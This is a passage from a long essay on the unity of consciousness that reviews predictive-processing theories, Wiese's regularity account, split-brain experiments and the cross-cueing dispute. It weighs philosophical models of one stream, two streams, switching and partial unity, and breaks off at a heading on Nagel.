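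But it is only a theory of the *sense* of unity. The schema represents attention as simpler than it is, so it could depict attention as unified when it actually consisted of several partly separate processes. The theory also covers only part of what Mary seems to experience. If she is attending to the song and barely notices the warmth of the wheel, a model of her attention to the song doesn't explain why the warmth belongs to the same experience.

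### The flash here and the beep over there

Inferring a common cause can't be what normally produces phenomenal unity, because consciousness stays unified even when the brain infers separate causes. When the beep registers 20 degrees from the flash, the model's odds against a common source are almost nine thousand to one. You would see the flash in one place and hear the beep in another, but you would still see the flash while hearing the beep, in a single experience.

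Bayne and Chalmers call two experiences *objectually* unified when the subject experiences them as directed at a single object, and they describe the binding problem as largely the problem of how this is possible. One part of the problem is how the brain brings separate pieces of information together so that a person can report a red square and a blue circle, rather than a blue square and a red circle. The other is why the person *experiences* a single red square. Solving both parts would still leave most of phenomenal unity unexplained, because most experiences are not directed at the same object. Someone can feel a pain in the shoulder and hear a bird singing without taking the two to be related. Körding and colleagues claim only a partial answer to how sights and sounds come to form one conscious percept.

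Hohwy goes further, suggesting that the brain has to settle on one overall picture of the world because a person can act on only one at a time, and that the content of experience is whatever that picture contains. This would explain why the flash and the beep both appear in experience, but by itself it explains only access unity.

Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025) offer a more ambitious account in *A beautiful loop*. They propose that interpretations of the brain's input compete to enter one model of the world, and that the ones that fit together and reduce uncertainty over the long term win. They call this selection *Bayesian binding*. In their account, the winning results then circulate back through the whole system, so that the model includes the information that it exists. They distinguish this from self-consciousness because the knowledge belongs to the model as a whole and not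 to any self represented inside it. On their theory, experience could be unified without a sense of self, which is close to the selfless snapshot consciousness Metzinger imagined.

Applying inference to the entire world-model, and not just to pairs of signals, is an improvement. Still, it is hard to see why a pain and a birdsong that neither support nor contradict each other should be experienced together just because both were selected for the model. *Consciousness in active inference* discusses a broader objection, that predictive processing cannot be used to determine which systems other than awake humans are conscious. Laukkonen and colleagues build on *active inference*, the part of the framework in which organisms also act to make their predictions come true. It derives from Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things act to keep their sensory input unsurprising.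 *Beyond the reducing valve* (Suzuki, 2026) reports the criticism that this principle is mathematics for building models, not an empirical theory. If so, the principle alone does not predict whether experience is unified, and the evidence has to come from tests of particular models built with it.

### Wiese's reply

Wanja Wiese thinks that people who raise this objection are asking for the wrong thing. In *Experienced Wholeness* (2017), Wiese identifies two requirements that philosophers place on phenomenal unity. It has to make a difference to what experience is like, and it has to connect everything a person is experiencing. Meeting both is hard. The way a colour fills a shape is easy to notice, and nobody can imagine the colour without any extent, but that connection holds only between the colour and the shape. A connection that also linked the pain and the birdsong would have to be so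 general that it is difficult to say what it adds to having both. Wiese argues that Bayne's single total experience has this problem, since it includes everything but doesn't explain what difference unity makes.

Wiese therefore stops requiring one relation that connects everything. His alternative, the *regularity account*, generalises an old principle from Gestalt psychology, the study of how people perceive wholes. If a few dots on a screen start moving in the same direction, they look like a group. Their shared motion is a regularity because knowing it helps to predict what each dot will do. According to the book's chapter *The Regularity Account of Phenomenal Unity*, when the brain tracks a regularity that predicts several features, objects or events, the person experiences a connection between them.

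Wiese defines a connecting regularity as a variable that predicts several other variables at once. The better it predicts them, the more strongly the person experiences them as a whole, though attention can also affect this. Unity therefore comes in degrees and in layers. For example, we experience a dancer as a whole, and a troupe moving in step as a weaker whole that contains her. Many such connections can be present at once, and Wiese agrees with Hill that no single one is *the* unity of consciousness.

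On this account, other regularities can connect the flash and the distant beep even though they are separate events. They happen at the same time, and both shift when you turn your head. Wiese adds that the experienced world and the experienced self may be connected to everything else a person experiences. That could explain why consciousness seems unified as a whole, even though the pain and the birdsong have no special link to each other.

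This is the most promising reply for the inferential account, and it improves on Masrour's similar view by specifying what the brain would have to do for a person to experience a connection. But the brain tracks many regularities without any experience, as when it keeps a person balanced, so the account needs another theory to explain why some of them are conscious. It also relies heavily on the self and the world to connect otherwise unrelated experiences. If the self is often the main link, experience should become less unified when the sense of self fades, unless the world alone can connect those experiences. Bayne would not expect unity to decrease.

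Wiese also disagrees with Bayne and Chalmers about access. Bayne and Chalmers used Sperling's letter grid to argue that phenomenal unity can survive when access unity fails. Wiese doubts that anyone experiences something without having some kind of access to it, and concludes that phenomenal unity always comes with access unity. On his view, Sperling's viewers experienced together only what they could have used together, perhaps a blurry grid with a few clear letters. A patient who cannot bring two contents together for any purpose might still experience them together if Bayne and Chalmers are right, but not if Wiese is.

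## What split-brain patients can and cannot do

Split-brain patients are probably the best candidates for people who have two experiences that they cannot bring together for any purpose. Surgeons cut their corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the two halves of the brain. In some laboratory tests, these patients can't combine what is shown to one hemisphere with what is shown to the other, but in other tests they can. Since 2017, researchers have been arguing about how divided the operation leaves them.

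### The operation and the crossed wiring

The first patients had the operation in Rochester, New York, in 1939. According to Rosen (2018), in *One Brain. Two Minds?*, researchers studied them extensively and found no significant change, a result many people accepted for two decades. It puzzled the brain researcher Roger Sperry, because the corpus callosum is by far the largest connection between the hemispheres. *A little history goes a long way* describes how Sperry tested cats and monkeys. He cut both the corpus callosum and the place where the optic nerves cross, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. The animals learned a task with one eye covered, and when he switched the cover to the other eye, one hemisphere could not recall what the other had learned.

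In the 1960s, Sperry and Gazzaniga found a way to show a picture to one hemisphere at a time in split-brain patients. They asked patients to stare at a central point and flashed the picture to one side, too briefly for their eyes to move to it. Only the opposite hemisphere received the picture, because each hemisphere receives only the opposite half of the scene. Covering one eye doesn't work, because each eye sends signals to both hemispheres. In ordinary life people move their eyes constantly, so both hemispheres soon see the whole scene.

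Each hemisphere also receives touch information about what the opposite hand is holding and controls that hand's fingers. Both hemispheres, however, have some control over the muscles nearer the shoulder on both sides of the body.

This wiring lets researchers set the same task in two ways. In an uncrossed trial, one hemisphere receives the stimulus and produces the response, as when the left hand picks out a picture that appeared on the left. In a crossed trial, one hemisphere receives the stimulus and the other must respond, as when a patient tries to name that picture, since the left hemisphere usually controls speech. Someone who succeeds on uncrossed trials and fails on crossed ones has the disconnection syndrome.

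Split-brain surgery never completely separates the hemispheres. Some surgeons cut the smaller bundles that join the two halves of the cortex as well as the corpus callosum, but none cut the connections deeper in the brain.

### The classic findings

When a picture appears on the left, a patient will often say that nothing was there, but then pick out the correct object with the left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand. His comments showed that he did not know why he had drawn it. The patient who pointed to a snow shovel and then invented a reason similarly did not know why he had chosen it.

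The same thing happens with touch. Gazzaniga (1988), in *Interhemispheric Integration*, describes a woman who easily named objects held out of sight in her right hand but couldn't name those in her left. She could find a matching object with her left hand, so her sense of touch in that hand was working. But she couldn't use it to find an object that the experimenter only named, and neither hand could recognise a shape that only the other had felt.

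Drawing tests can make it easy to overestimate what the hemispheres share. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, in *Unifying control over the body* (2018), describe a patient, J.W., who saw the word "arrow" on one side and "bow" on the other. His left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the two words. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a hot dog. It seems that each hemisphere drew its own word, and that the left hemisphere had enough control of the left hand to do so.

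Joe once named a number that he had seen only on the left. Donald and Valerie MacKay flashed a digit there and taught him a version of "20 questions". He guessed numbers aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the answer was higher or lower, until he said the right one. This looks like a conversation between someone who knows the answer and someone who doesn't. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that Joe knew the number all along but had trouble putting it into words, and the game helped him find the word. The result is consistent with both readings, so other evidence is needed to decide between them.

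In 1972, Jerre Levy, Colwyn Trevarthen and Sperry showed patients *chimeric* faces, each made from half of one person's face on the left and half of another's on the right. Each hemisphere saw a different person, so a patient's answer showed which hemisphere was in control. Levy and Trevarthen valued this method because it measures a hemisphere's readiness to take control of a task as well as its ability to do it. Patients mostly named the person on the right when asked to name the face, but mostly chose the person on the left when asked to find the same face in a set. These results fit the idea that the hemispheres have different strengths. But patients still chose the face on the left when they answered with the right hand, which does not fit the classic account, because the hemisphere that controls that hand had seen only the other person.

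In a few tasks, patients do better than healthy people. In a 1985 study, patients could remember two different sequences of patterns, one on each side of the visual field, and match a later sequence to either of them, which healthy volunteers couldn't do. In a 1994 study, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was split between the two sides as when it was all on one side, while healthy volunteers were no faster. Volz and colleagues think these results show two separate streams of visual perception. Their opponents reply that healthy people also do better with divided displays in some other experiments.

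### What still gets across

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients are hard to tell from anyone else. Joseph Bogen, who operated on some of them, wrote of their "social ordinariness", and the patients themselves report feeling unchanged. Anecdotes describe odd incidents soon after surgery, when, according to de Haan and colleagues, a hand may move outside a patient's conscious control. Nobody has studied the patients' everyday behaviour in much detail. Even if a patient had two separate minds, both would usually have the same information and little reason to disagree, since the patient's eyes keep moving and both hemispheres hear the same conversations.

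More surprisingly, some information crosses over even under laboratory conditions:

- If two dots flash one after the other in nearby places, people see a single dot move. Patients can tell whether this happened even when one dot was on each side.
- If two tilted lines have a gap between them, patients can tell whether the lines would meet or run parallel, even with one line on each side.
- Patients can report that something appeared, and where, anywhere in view, with either hand or aloud. De Haan and colleagues say this holds for every patient and every kind of stimulus so far tested.

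Given the last of these findings, a patient who says "nothing" after a picture appears on the left may mean that they couldn't tell what the picture was, as De Haan and colleagues suggest.

Patients also differ. Most can't say whether a shape shown on the left matches one shown on the right, but a few can. The right hemisphere's language ability also varies, which affects what tests can reveal about it. Corballis (2010) recalls finding that one patient could mentally rotate shapes only with the right hemisphere. In later patients, neither hemisphere seemed able to do it, perhaps because their right hemispheres couldn't follow the instructions.

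### Two patients who could answer either way

The classic account predicts that the left hand will do well with pictures on the left and badly with those on the right, while the right hand and the voice will do the reverse. This account had been in textbooks for decades when *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) described it as "not universally true".

Yair Pinto's group in Amsterdam tested two patients, DDC and DDV, at least ten years after their operations. The researchers showed something on one side of a screen, checked with an eye-tracker that the patient was looking at the centre, and had the patient answer with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud. Both patients were nearly perfect at detecting whether anything had appeared, and well above chance at indicating where. It made no difference which hand they used or whether they spoke.

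The researchers then gave one of the patients harder tasks. As in the classic studies, he could compare two pictures shown on the same side, but not two shown on opposite sides. He was better at matching pictures to other pictures on the left, and to words on the right, so the two hemispheres seemed to process what they saw separately. But how he answered still made no difference. He was better at picture matching on the left even when he answered aloud, although on the classic account his speaking hemisphere shouldn't have seen those pictures. He also rated his confidence in each answer, and since he was more confident when he was right, the researchers concluded that he was conscious of what he was reporting.

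They took these results to mean that the operation had split the patients' perception but left one person who perceived everything and controlled the whole body. The data show only that information from either side could reach both hands and the voice, which is a kind of access unity. They don't show how the information got there.

### The dispute over cross-cueing

Volz and Gazzaniga thought that the hemispheres might be signaling each other through the patient's body. In an example from the Brains Blog, a patient who has seen a key on the left can't say what it was, but after pointing to a picture of a key with his left hand, he can say "key". His left hemisphere has presumably seen where the hand went.

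Pinto's group had considered whether one hemisphere was cueing the other, and rejected the idea. They thought a cue could carry only about one bit of information, enough to choose between two options but not to do their tasks. The patient also performed differently on the two sides, and the set-up kept his hands from touching. Finally, when he responded to the colour of a circle, he was no slower on crossed trials, where the circle and the responding hand were on opposite sides, although sending a cue should take time.

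Volz and Gazzaniga replied that cues can be much subtler than one hand touching the other. The eye-tracker had monitored the patients' gaze while the stimulus was on the screen, but not while they were answering. A right hemisphere that had seen a dot at the upper left could move the eyes slightly in that direction, and the left hemisphere could detect the movement and point to the correct place. Patients who have lived without a corpus callosum for many years have had time to learn this, perhaps without being aware of it.

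There is some direct evidence that patients use tricks of this kind. In 1971, Gazzaniga and the neuroscientist Steven Hillyard flashed numbers to two patients. When there were only two possible numbers, both patients could name the ones on the left, but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than for numbers on the right. One of them, L.B., could name any number from 2 to 9, and took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted up silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

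Volz and colleagues point out that Pinto's group did not report reaction times for the experiments in which patients spoke, so nobody can check them for similar delays. They add that each hemisphere might direct simple pointing movements of the hand on its own side without any exchange of information. But this can't explain the spoken answers. Pinto's group reported that patients recognised objects well above chance however they answered, whereas by Volz and colleagues' account, the patient could report where things were on crossed trials but not what they were. Volz and colleagues would expect this if a tiny movement can signal a place more easily than an object.

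In their reply, *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients* (2017), Pinto and two colleagues complained that nobody had defined cross-cueing clearly, and Volz and colleagues agreed that this was a problem. It is a serious problem, because if even the smallest movement counts as a cue, it is hard to imagine an experiment that could rule cross-cueing out. Volz and colleagues recommended continuously recording eye and muscle movements, which would help.

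In a third letter, the psychologist Michael Corballis and colleagues argued in 2018 that both sides of the debate were paying too much attention to cues. They pointed to a second visual pathway, which runs through the midbrain and has its own connection between the two halves of the brain. It would carry rough information about where things are, the kind that crosses over most reliably.

The 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues had twelve authors from both sides of the debate, including Pinto, Volz, Hillyard and Corballis. They agreed that the operation disrupts a great deal but that some control of action seems to remain unified. They also agreed that pathways deep in the brain, control of an arm by the hemisphere on the same side, and cross-cueing might all contribute to this unity. They judged the evidence insufficient to decide whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or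 two.

They also proposed a better test, in which the patient chooses one of four options and signals the choice only by imagining something, such as a particular activity. A brain scanner could then read each hemisphere's choice separately, without either having to move or speak. Two independent minds should often choose differently. But frequent agreement would not prove there was only one mind, since two minds with the same past might like the same options.

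### A patient who was confident and wrong

In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues tested DDC again. They flashed two simple shapes for 0.12 seconds, either both on one side or one on each, and asked him whether they were the same. He could do the task when both shapes were on one side, but did no better than guessing when there was one on each. Yet he remarked that the trials with a shape on each side were much easier, and he was highly confident on 52 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent of the trials with both shapes on one side.

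Most people would find them easier, because the shapes were closer to the centre of view. DDC apparently still had a sense of seeing a whole scene, despite losing an ability that normally accompanies it. This is one of the clearest cases in which someone has the impression of unity without access unity.

In a second experiment, DDC saw a square or a circle on one side and, after a pause, a question mark or an X on either side. If he saw an X, he had to choose an X. If he saw a question mark, he had to identify the earlier shape. He was right on 80.8 per cent of trials when the two stimuli were on opposite sides and on 74.2 per cent when they were on the same side. The researchers concluded that he could combine information from both sides if he did it deliberately, one step at a time.

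The trials with an X are easy, since he could ignore the first shape. On the trials with a question mark, he scored 68.7 per cent across sides and 58.7 per cent within one side. These scores are modest, because someone who recognised the question mark and then guessed between a square and a circle would be right half the time. Choosing between two known shapes also takes only one bit of information, the amount Pinto's group had said a cue could carry. They doubt that cueing was responsible, because patients ought to notice such a strategy and hadn't mentioned one.

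### Three new patients, and one with a centimetre left

Few surgeons now cut the whole corpus callosum, so new patients are rare. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested four patients in Germany (*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, 2025). Three, NR, TJ and LJ, had undergone complete callosotomies between six months and three years earlier. The fourth, BT, kept about a centimetre of the *splenium*, the rear end of the corpus callosum, because of technical difficulties during the operation. He took his main tests about six years or more after surgery.

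The tests were simple enough to do at the bedside. In one, the patient looked at the experimenter's nose and said how many fingers the experimenter was holding up on one side. In another, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same spot with the same hand or the matching spot on the other hand. In a third, patients named objects by touch. The second, fourth and sixth rows of scores show the crossed trials.

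| Test | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers seen on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
| Counting fingers seen on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |
| Locating a touch with the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Locating a touch with the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

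TJ attempted only one object with her left hand because she insisted she couldn't feel anything there. But she could easily locate touches with that hand, so it wasn't numb. Apparently her right hemisphere felt the object and her left hemisphere, which controls speech, did not. She also followed only 4 of 12 spoken instructions to make a gesture with her left hand, but copied all 9 gestures the experimenter made.

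She then tried to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. With her right hand she couldn't even form a two-by-two square, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. With her left hand she quickly completed five of six patterns and made a mirror image of the sixth. Bekir and colleagues think her left hemisphere had invented an explanation for its failure, as Gazzaniga's patient did for the shovel. Her explanation was wrong about her eyes, but it may not have been pure invention, because if the left hemisphere is poor at working out how shapes fit together, the blocks may well have looked wrong to it.

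Some of these scores are weaker evidence than others. Bekir and colleagues counted a patient as disconnected if the uncrossed score was better than chance and the crossed score wasn't, but three trials are too few to reliably detect a small advantage over chance. LJ failed to locate any of three touches with the opposite hand, but a person who could do it half the time would miss all three one time in eight. TJ's score of 4 out of 30 is much stronger evidence, because someone who could do it half the time would score that badly only about three times in 100,000.

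NR is the least clear case. He named three of five objects with his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues treat as guesswork because there were only five objects. But guessing would be unlikely to produce three correct names unless NR knew which five objects to expect. He also copied every block pattern with both hands and made only one mistake when gesturing with his left hand. His family said he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation. The researchers stopped some tests early to spare patients frustration, so the numbers of trials were uneven and several comparisons were too small to reach statistical significance.

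Bekir and colleagues conclude that there was no sign of the "motor unity" that Pinto's group had reported, and that cross-cueing may explain the earlier results. The touch scores are the best support for this. De Haan, Fabri and colleagues (2020) had found that patients could use either hand to indicate where on the body someone had touched them, whereas TJ clearly couldn't do so across her hands. But the earlier test used touches on the arms and legs, while the German patients had to tell one finger from another.

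The finger-counting test is weaker support because patients always answered aloud. It shows only that they did worse on the left, and Pinto's group had also found differences between the sides but claimed that the way of answering makes no difference. Testing that claim would require patients to answer with the left hand too. Bekir and colleagues acknowledge that they should add this condition.

BT's results were surprising. The splenium mainly connects visual areas, so the researchers expected him to pass the visual tests and fail the others, but he passed them all. He also judged correctly on 9 of 10 trials whether the numbers of fingers on his two sides matched, compared with NR's 4 of 10. Earlier patients who had kept only the splenium failed some tests, but their doctors had tested them within months of surgery, or they may have kept less of it. BT's brain may have reorganised itself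 around the remaining fibres, and imaging of his brain activity also suggests this. He may also never have had any symptoms, since nobody tested him in the first years after the operation.

All four patients still had the deeper connections between the hemispheres, but only BT passed every test. Those connections alone are therefore not enough to carry the information that tasks like these require, at least in the first few years after surgery.

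Both sides presented their case again in March 2026 at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*. De Haan repeated the findings from DDC and DDV but stated the conclusion more cautiously. The 2017 paper had said that the surgery "does not create" two conscious perceivers, and de Haan now said that it "does not necessarily" create two conscious agents. Michael Miller, who led the German study with Volz and Gazzaniga among its authors, reported that some of the new patients had done a computerised version of Pinto's 2017 task with eye-tracking and showed no sign of unified control.

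Miller's summary of the talk included no scores, so it is hard to tell how firmly the new result contradicts the old one. Both could be correct, because DDC and DDV had lived without a corpus callosum for at least ten years before Pinto tested them, and the German patients with complete callosotomies for at most three. Repeating the same task with TJ and LJ over the next decade would show whether patients gradually learn to share information between their hemispheres, and recording their eye and muscle movements each time might show how.

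## How many streams, minds and persons a split brain contains

People argued about what a divided brain would contain long before surgeons divided one. In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one self into two, just as a worm cut in half becomes two worms. The British psychologist William McDougall, who believed in something like a soul, expected consciousness to stay whole. According to the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter's 2018 book *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, McDougall asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to perform the operation on him if he ever became incurably ill, to prove that it would.

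Nobody took up the offer, and the operation would have proved less than McDougall hoped. He would probably have said afterwards that he felt whole, as split-brain patients generally do. But the left hemisphere usually controls speech, so he could have said this even if his right hemisphere had separate experiences. Any count has to be inferred from behaviour, and the number may depend on whether one is counting streams of consciousness, minds or persons.

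### The argument for disunity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which a screen shows a split-brain patient the word "TAXABLE" so that TAX reaches only the right hemisphere and ABLE only the left. Asked what the word was, the patient says "able" while the left hand writes "tax". Suppose the patient is also afraid, and the fear can affect both what the patient says and what the left hand does.

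Lövgren (2025), in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, argues for disunity from a similar test with the words "key" and "ring". Applied to TAXABLE, the argument runs:

1. The patient consciously sees TAX and consciously sees ABLE, at about the same time.
2. The patient cannot use the two together in speech, reasoning or action.
3. The best explanation is that there is nothing it is like for the patient to see them together.
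4. So if the patient is one subject, that subject's experiences are not all phenomenally unified.

The second step holds for any patient who behaves in this way. In 2003, Bayne and Chalmers resisted the third step by comparing the patients to Sperling's viewers, who seemed to see more letters than they could report. Bayne's *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008) gave two reasons for dropping the comparison. First, split-brain patients don't say, as Sperling's viewers did, that they saw more than they could name. Second, a limit on processing can't explain why the left hand can use TAX but the voice can't, since "tax" is no harder to say than "able".

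Bayne accepts that a failure of access unity is usually good evidence of disunity, but he doesn't treat it as proof. In one experiment, people had to press a key as fast as possible if they saw a certain letter, which the display partly masked. They often pressed correctly and then apologised for making a mistake, as if information about the letter could guide their hands but not their speech.

Some early researchers rejected the first step, arguing that the right hemisphere isn't conscious because it can't talk. Bayne points out that by this standard infants and people who have lost their language wouldn't be conscious either. A more serious suggestion is that the right hemisphere has something like blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage guess correctly about things they say they can't see. Lövgren replies that a thirsty person with blindsight won't reach for a glass of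 water in the blind area. But a split-brain patient who has seen "key" on the left understands the word, works out what a key would feel like and picks one out by touch.

Four accounts remain, and they differ most clearly over the fear.

| Account | What the patient experiences | Number of fears |
|---|---|---|
| Two streams | TAX with a fear and, separately but at the same time, ABLE with a fear | Two |
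| Switch | TAX with a fear, then ABLE with a fear | One at a time |
| Partial unity | TAX with a fear, and ABLE with that same fear, but not TAX with ABLE | One |
| Depends on the situation | Two streams during the test, one stream in ordinary life | Two during the test, otherwise one |

### Two streams and two fears

On the two-stream model, a split-brain patient's experiences fall into two sets. Each experience is phenomenally unified with everything in its own set and with nothing in the other. This is the obvious reading of the TAXABLE test, and it predicts that whatever one hemisphere registers stays on that side.

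Patients' abilities don't divide so cleanly. One patient, N.G., couldn't match a pattern felt with her right hand to one seen on the left, but she could match a pattern felt with her left hand to one seen on the right. She could also compare things on opposite sides of her view, yet couldn't name what she saw on the left. L.B., the patient who counted silently until a number "stood out", could name things on the left but couldn't compare things on opposite sides.

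The fear is a particular problem for the two-stream view. The operation leaves the deep connections between the hemispheres intact, and many researchers think that emotional experience depends on structures deep in the brain. If so, one fear seems to accompany both words. Two-stream theorists can answer that the patient has two fears that feel exactly alike, one with TAX and the other with ABLE. They explain everyday life in the same way, saying that each stream nearly duplicates the other because the patient's eyes keep moving.

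Bayne calls this the "duplication gambit" and thinks it fails. On his way of counting experiences, one subject can't have two identical fears at once. Experiences could instead be counted by their location in the brain, but Bayne objects with a thought experiment. Imagine having two identical visual experiences, only one of which is unified with a sound. You couldn't tell by introspection which one it was, or even that there were two. He concludes that allowing duplicates would separate phenomenal unity from what experience is like.

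That argument assumes a single person who can survey both experiences. If a patient has two streams, nobody can introspect across them, so we would expect the patient not to notice a second fear. *Counting Minds and Mental States*, a reply to an earlier paper by Schechter, argues against a complete ban on duplicate experiences using the pushmi-pullyu, an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. If a lion roars, both heads hear it, and the one animal seems to have two experiences of the same kind.

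Bayne's other objection is better. Even if the streams shared all their perceptions, they would presumably differ in their thoughts and intentions, and the same fear could prompt one hemisphere to run and the other to keep still. So copying does not explain why split-brain patients behave so much like everyone else. The two-stream theorist has to add a claim about the brain, that one hemisphere usually takes charge, which may well be true.

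### Streams that come and go with the situation

The philosophers Susan Hurley, Michael Tye, Adrian Downey and Peter Godfrey-Smith have defended versions of the view that the number of streams varies. On this view, patients have two streams during a demanding test and one, spread over both hemispheres, in ordinary life. This fits the contrast between their divided behaviour in the laboratory and their unified behaviour elsewhere better than any fixed number does. But the corpus callosum is just as severed in ordinary life as it is during a test. Bayne adds that hard tasks don't split anyone else's consciousness, so it's unclear why they should split a patient's.

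Hurley argued in 1998 that the physical basis of experience can extend beyond the brain. If the word TAXABLE stays on the screen and the patient is free to look around, an eye movement that either hemisphere starts will bring the whole word to both. On Hurley's view, this loop from movement to new sensation can unify experience across the separated hemispheres. Flashing the word for a tenth of a second prevents this, because the word disappears before the eyes can move.

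Godfrey-Smith supports the idea with evidence from animals. Only placental mammals have extensive direct connections between the hemispheres. Birds have fewer and fish hardly any, and the two sides of their brains often do different jobs. Yet a fish acts as one animal, and Godfrey-Smith suggests that its unity depends partly on moving as a single body.

A fish's behaviour is evidence of one agent, though, and much weaker evidence of one field of experience. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs also respond continually to each other's movements, but their experiences don't merge. Schechter and Bayne draw the boundary of the mind at the senses and muscles, so anything that leaves through the muscles and returns through the senses counts as communication. Hurley's side needs a reason to draw the boundary elsewhere for split-brain patients that doesn't also merge the two people carrying the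 sofa. Godfrey-Smith suggests that two streams might sometimes become only partially unified. This requires the loop through muscles and senses to do less unifying, but it also requires partial unity to be possible.

### One stream that changes sides

Jerre Levy showed patients faces made of two different halves and at first concluded that each hemisphere consciously saw its own half. She changed her mind because the patients never objected to their own answers. When the right hemisphere chose a face, nothing in the patient's words or expression suggested that the left hemisphere had seen a different one. Levy proposed that consciousness moves between the hemispheres along with attention, and Bayne took up this proposal as the *switch model*. It implies that the patient sees TAX or ABLE but never both at the same moment, which is consistent with the Unity Thesis.

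There is some evidence for Bayne's view that consciousness moves from one hemisphere to the other after the operation. In a 1973 study, six patients could report numerals or dots on either side alone, but missed a great deal when there was something to report on both sides. Other researchers found that the separated hemispheres couldn't choose actions independently at the same time. Bayne also argues that consciousness depends on deep structures that the operation doesn't divide, which would explain how it can move between the hemispheres. An emotion such as fear could then persist throughout while the words changed.

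A similar effect occurs in healthy people. Milner and Dunne showed volunteers faces made of two halves for a tenth of a second, with a white strip hiding the join. The volunteers had great difficulty noticing that the halves didn't match, and reported one complete face. Their spoken answers favoured the right half, and the answers they gave with the left hand favoured the left half. Bayne thinks visual experience switched sides here too. A two-stream theorist could claim instead that the volunteers briefly had two streams, so the pattern of answers does little by itself to settle how many streams they had.

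The switch model's main difficulty is that patients hardly ever notice a switch, although people usually notice abrupt changes in what they see. Bayne compares them to people with neglect, a disorder in which brain damage makes them ignore one side of space. In one study, patients with neglect imagined standing in the cathedral square in Milan and left out the buildings on their left. When they imagined facing the other way, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had just listed, without any sign of concern. So damage can hide a gap from the person who has it. But those patients have lost track of half a scene, and the switch model also has to explain why patients don't notice the moment of change.

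The evidence about attention is also mixed. The patients searched divided displays faster, which suggests that both hemispheres were searching at once. Christopher Hill, who doubts that unity is any single relation, adds that attending to one spot on the left reduces attention to nearby spots on the left but has little effect on attention to the right.

Lövgren objects that, on this model, the patient uses TAX in a complicated task while unaware of it, though such behaviour normally convinces us that someone is aware. Bayne can say that the patient became aware of TAX just in time to write it. But if switches can happen as fast as the behaviour requires, it's hard to see what observation would count against them.

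### Partial unity

Michael Lockwood proposed in 1989 that the experiences of TAX and ABLE are each unified with the fear but not with each other. Bayne concedes that the raw data fit this proposal better than they fit the two-stream view. The proposal also allows degrees of unity, so a patient could be nearly unified at home and much less so in front of a screen, and N.G. could be more unified than L.B.

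Partial unity requires giving up the assumption that phenomenal unity is *transitive*. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, and "next door to" isn't. If phenomenal unity is transitive and a single fear is unified with both TAX and ABLE, then TAX must be unified with ABLE, contrary to the test. So either phenomenal unity isn't transitive, which allows partial unity, or there are two fears, neither unified with both words, which is duplication.

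Hurley doubted that anything could make it true that a patient had one fear rather than two. Schechter (2014), in *Partial Unity of Consciousness*, tried to supply a rule for counting experiences, based on which of the brain's control systems can use a given content. According to *Counting Minds and Mental States*, the rule says that a content belongs to one experience if it is available to all of an organism's conscious control systems. But it also says that a content belongs to as many experiences as there are sets of systems that can use it, and that systems form one set only if they have access to mostly the same contents.

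These principles conflict when the hemispheres share the fear but little else. Suppose that one has TAX and much more from the left side, and the other has ABLE and much more from the right. The fear is available to the control systems in both hemispheres, so by one principle there is one fear. But those systems form two sets, so by another there are two.

An alternative is to count experiences as one stream whenever a chain of unified pairs, of any length, connects them. That gives a definite answer, but two experiences a hundred links apart would belong to the same stream despite having almost nothing to do with each other. Any limit on the chain's length would be arbitrary. If the limit were three links, adding one experience in the middle could also split a stream in two, and nothing would determine where the split came.

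Many philosophers reject partial unity before considering these details, because they find it inconceivable. In 2008 Bayne thought our acquaintance with our own experience seems to show that two experiences unified with a third must be unified with each other. He put less weight on this point than others had, and by 2010 he claimed only that we fail to see how partial unity is possible. A stronger objection is that nothing would count as imagining partial unity, because there is no single point of view from which to imagine it.

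Schechter replies that this objection would rule out the two-stream model too. You can imagine seeing TAX while afraid, and then imagine seeing ABLE while afraid, but no point of view lets you imagine having both streams at once. If the objection were sound, we could conclude by reflection alone that split-brain patients have a single unified stream, which is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that if partial unity is real, we should expect to fail when we try to imagine it. A partially unified subject has no perspective that takes in everything, so anyone who tries to imagine one from the inside will either leave something out or join things that ought to be separate. This seems a sufficient answer to the objection, though it shows only that partial unity might be possible.

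Schechter nevertheless rejects partial unity for actual patients, for a different reason. Suppose there is independent evidence that the perspective containing TAX belongs to one subject and the perspective containing ABLE to another. A single fear in both perspectives would then belong to two subjects. But experiences are partly distinguished by whose they are, so there must be two fears. The argument's weak point is its assumption that two subjects can't share an experience. If subjects depend on brain activity, two of them might depend on some of the same activity, and that activity might be enough for a single fear that both have.

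None of the current experiments could distinguish one shared fear from two matching ones, but they make it likely that the experiences of TAX and ABLE are not unified in the patients with the clearest disconnection.

### Nagel's five options

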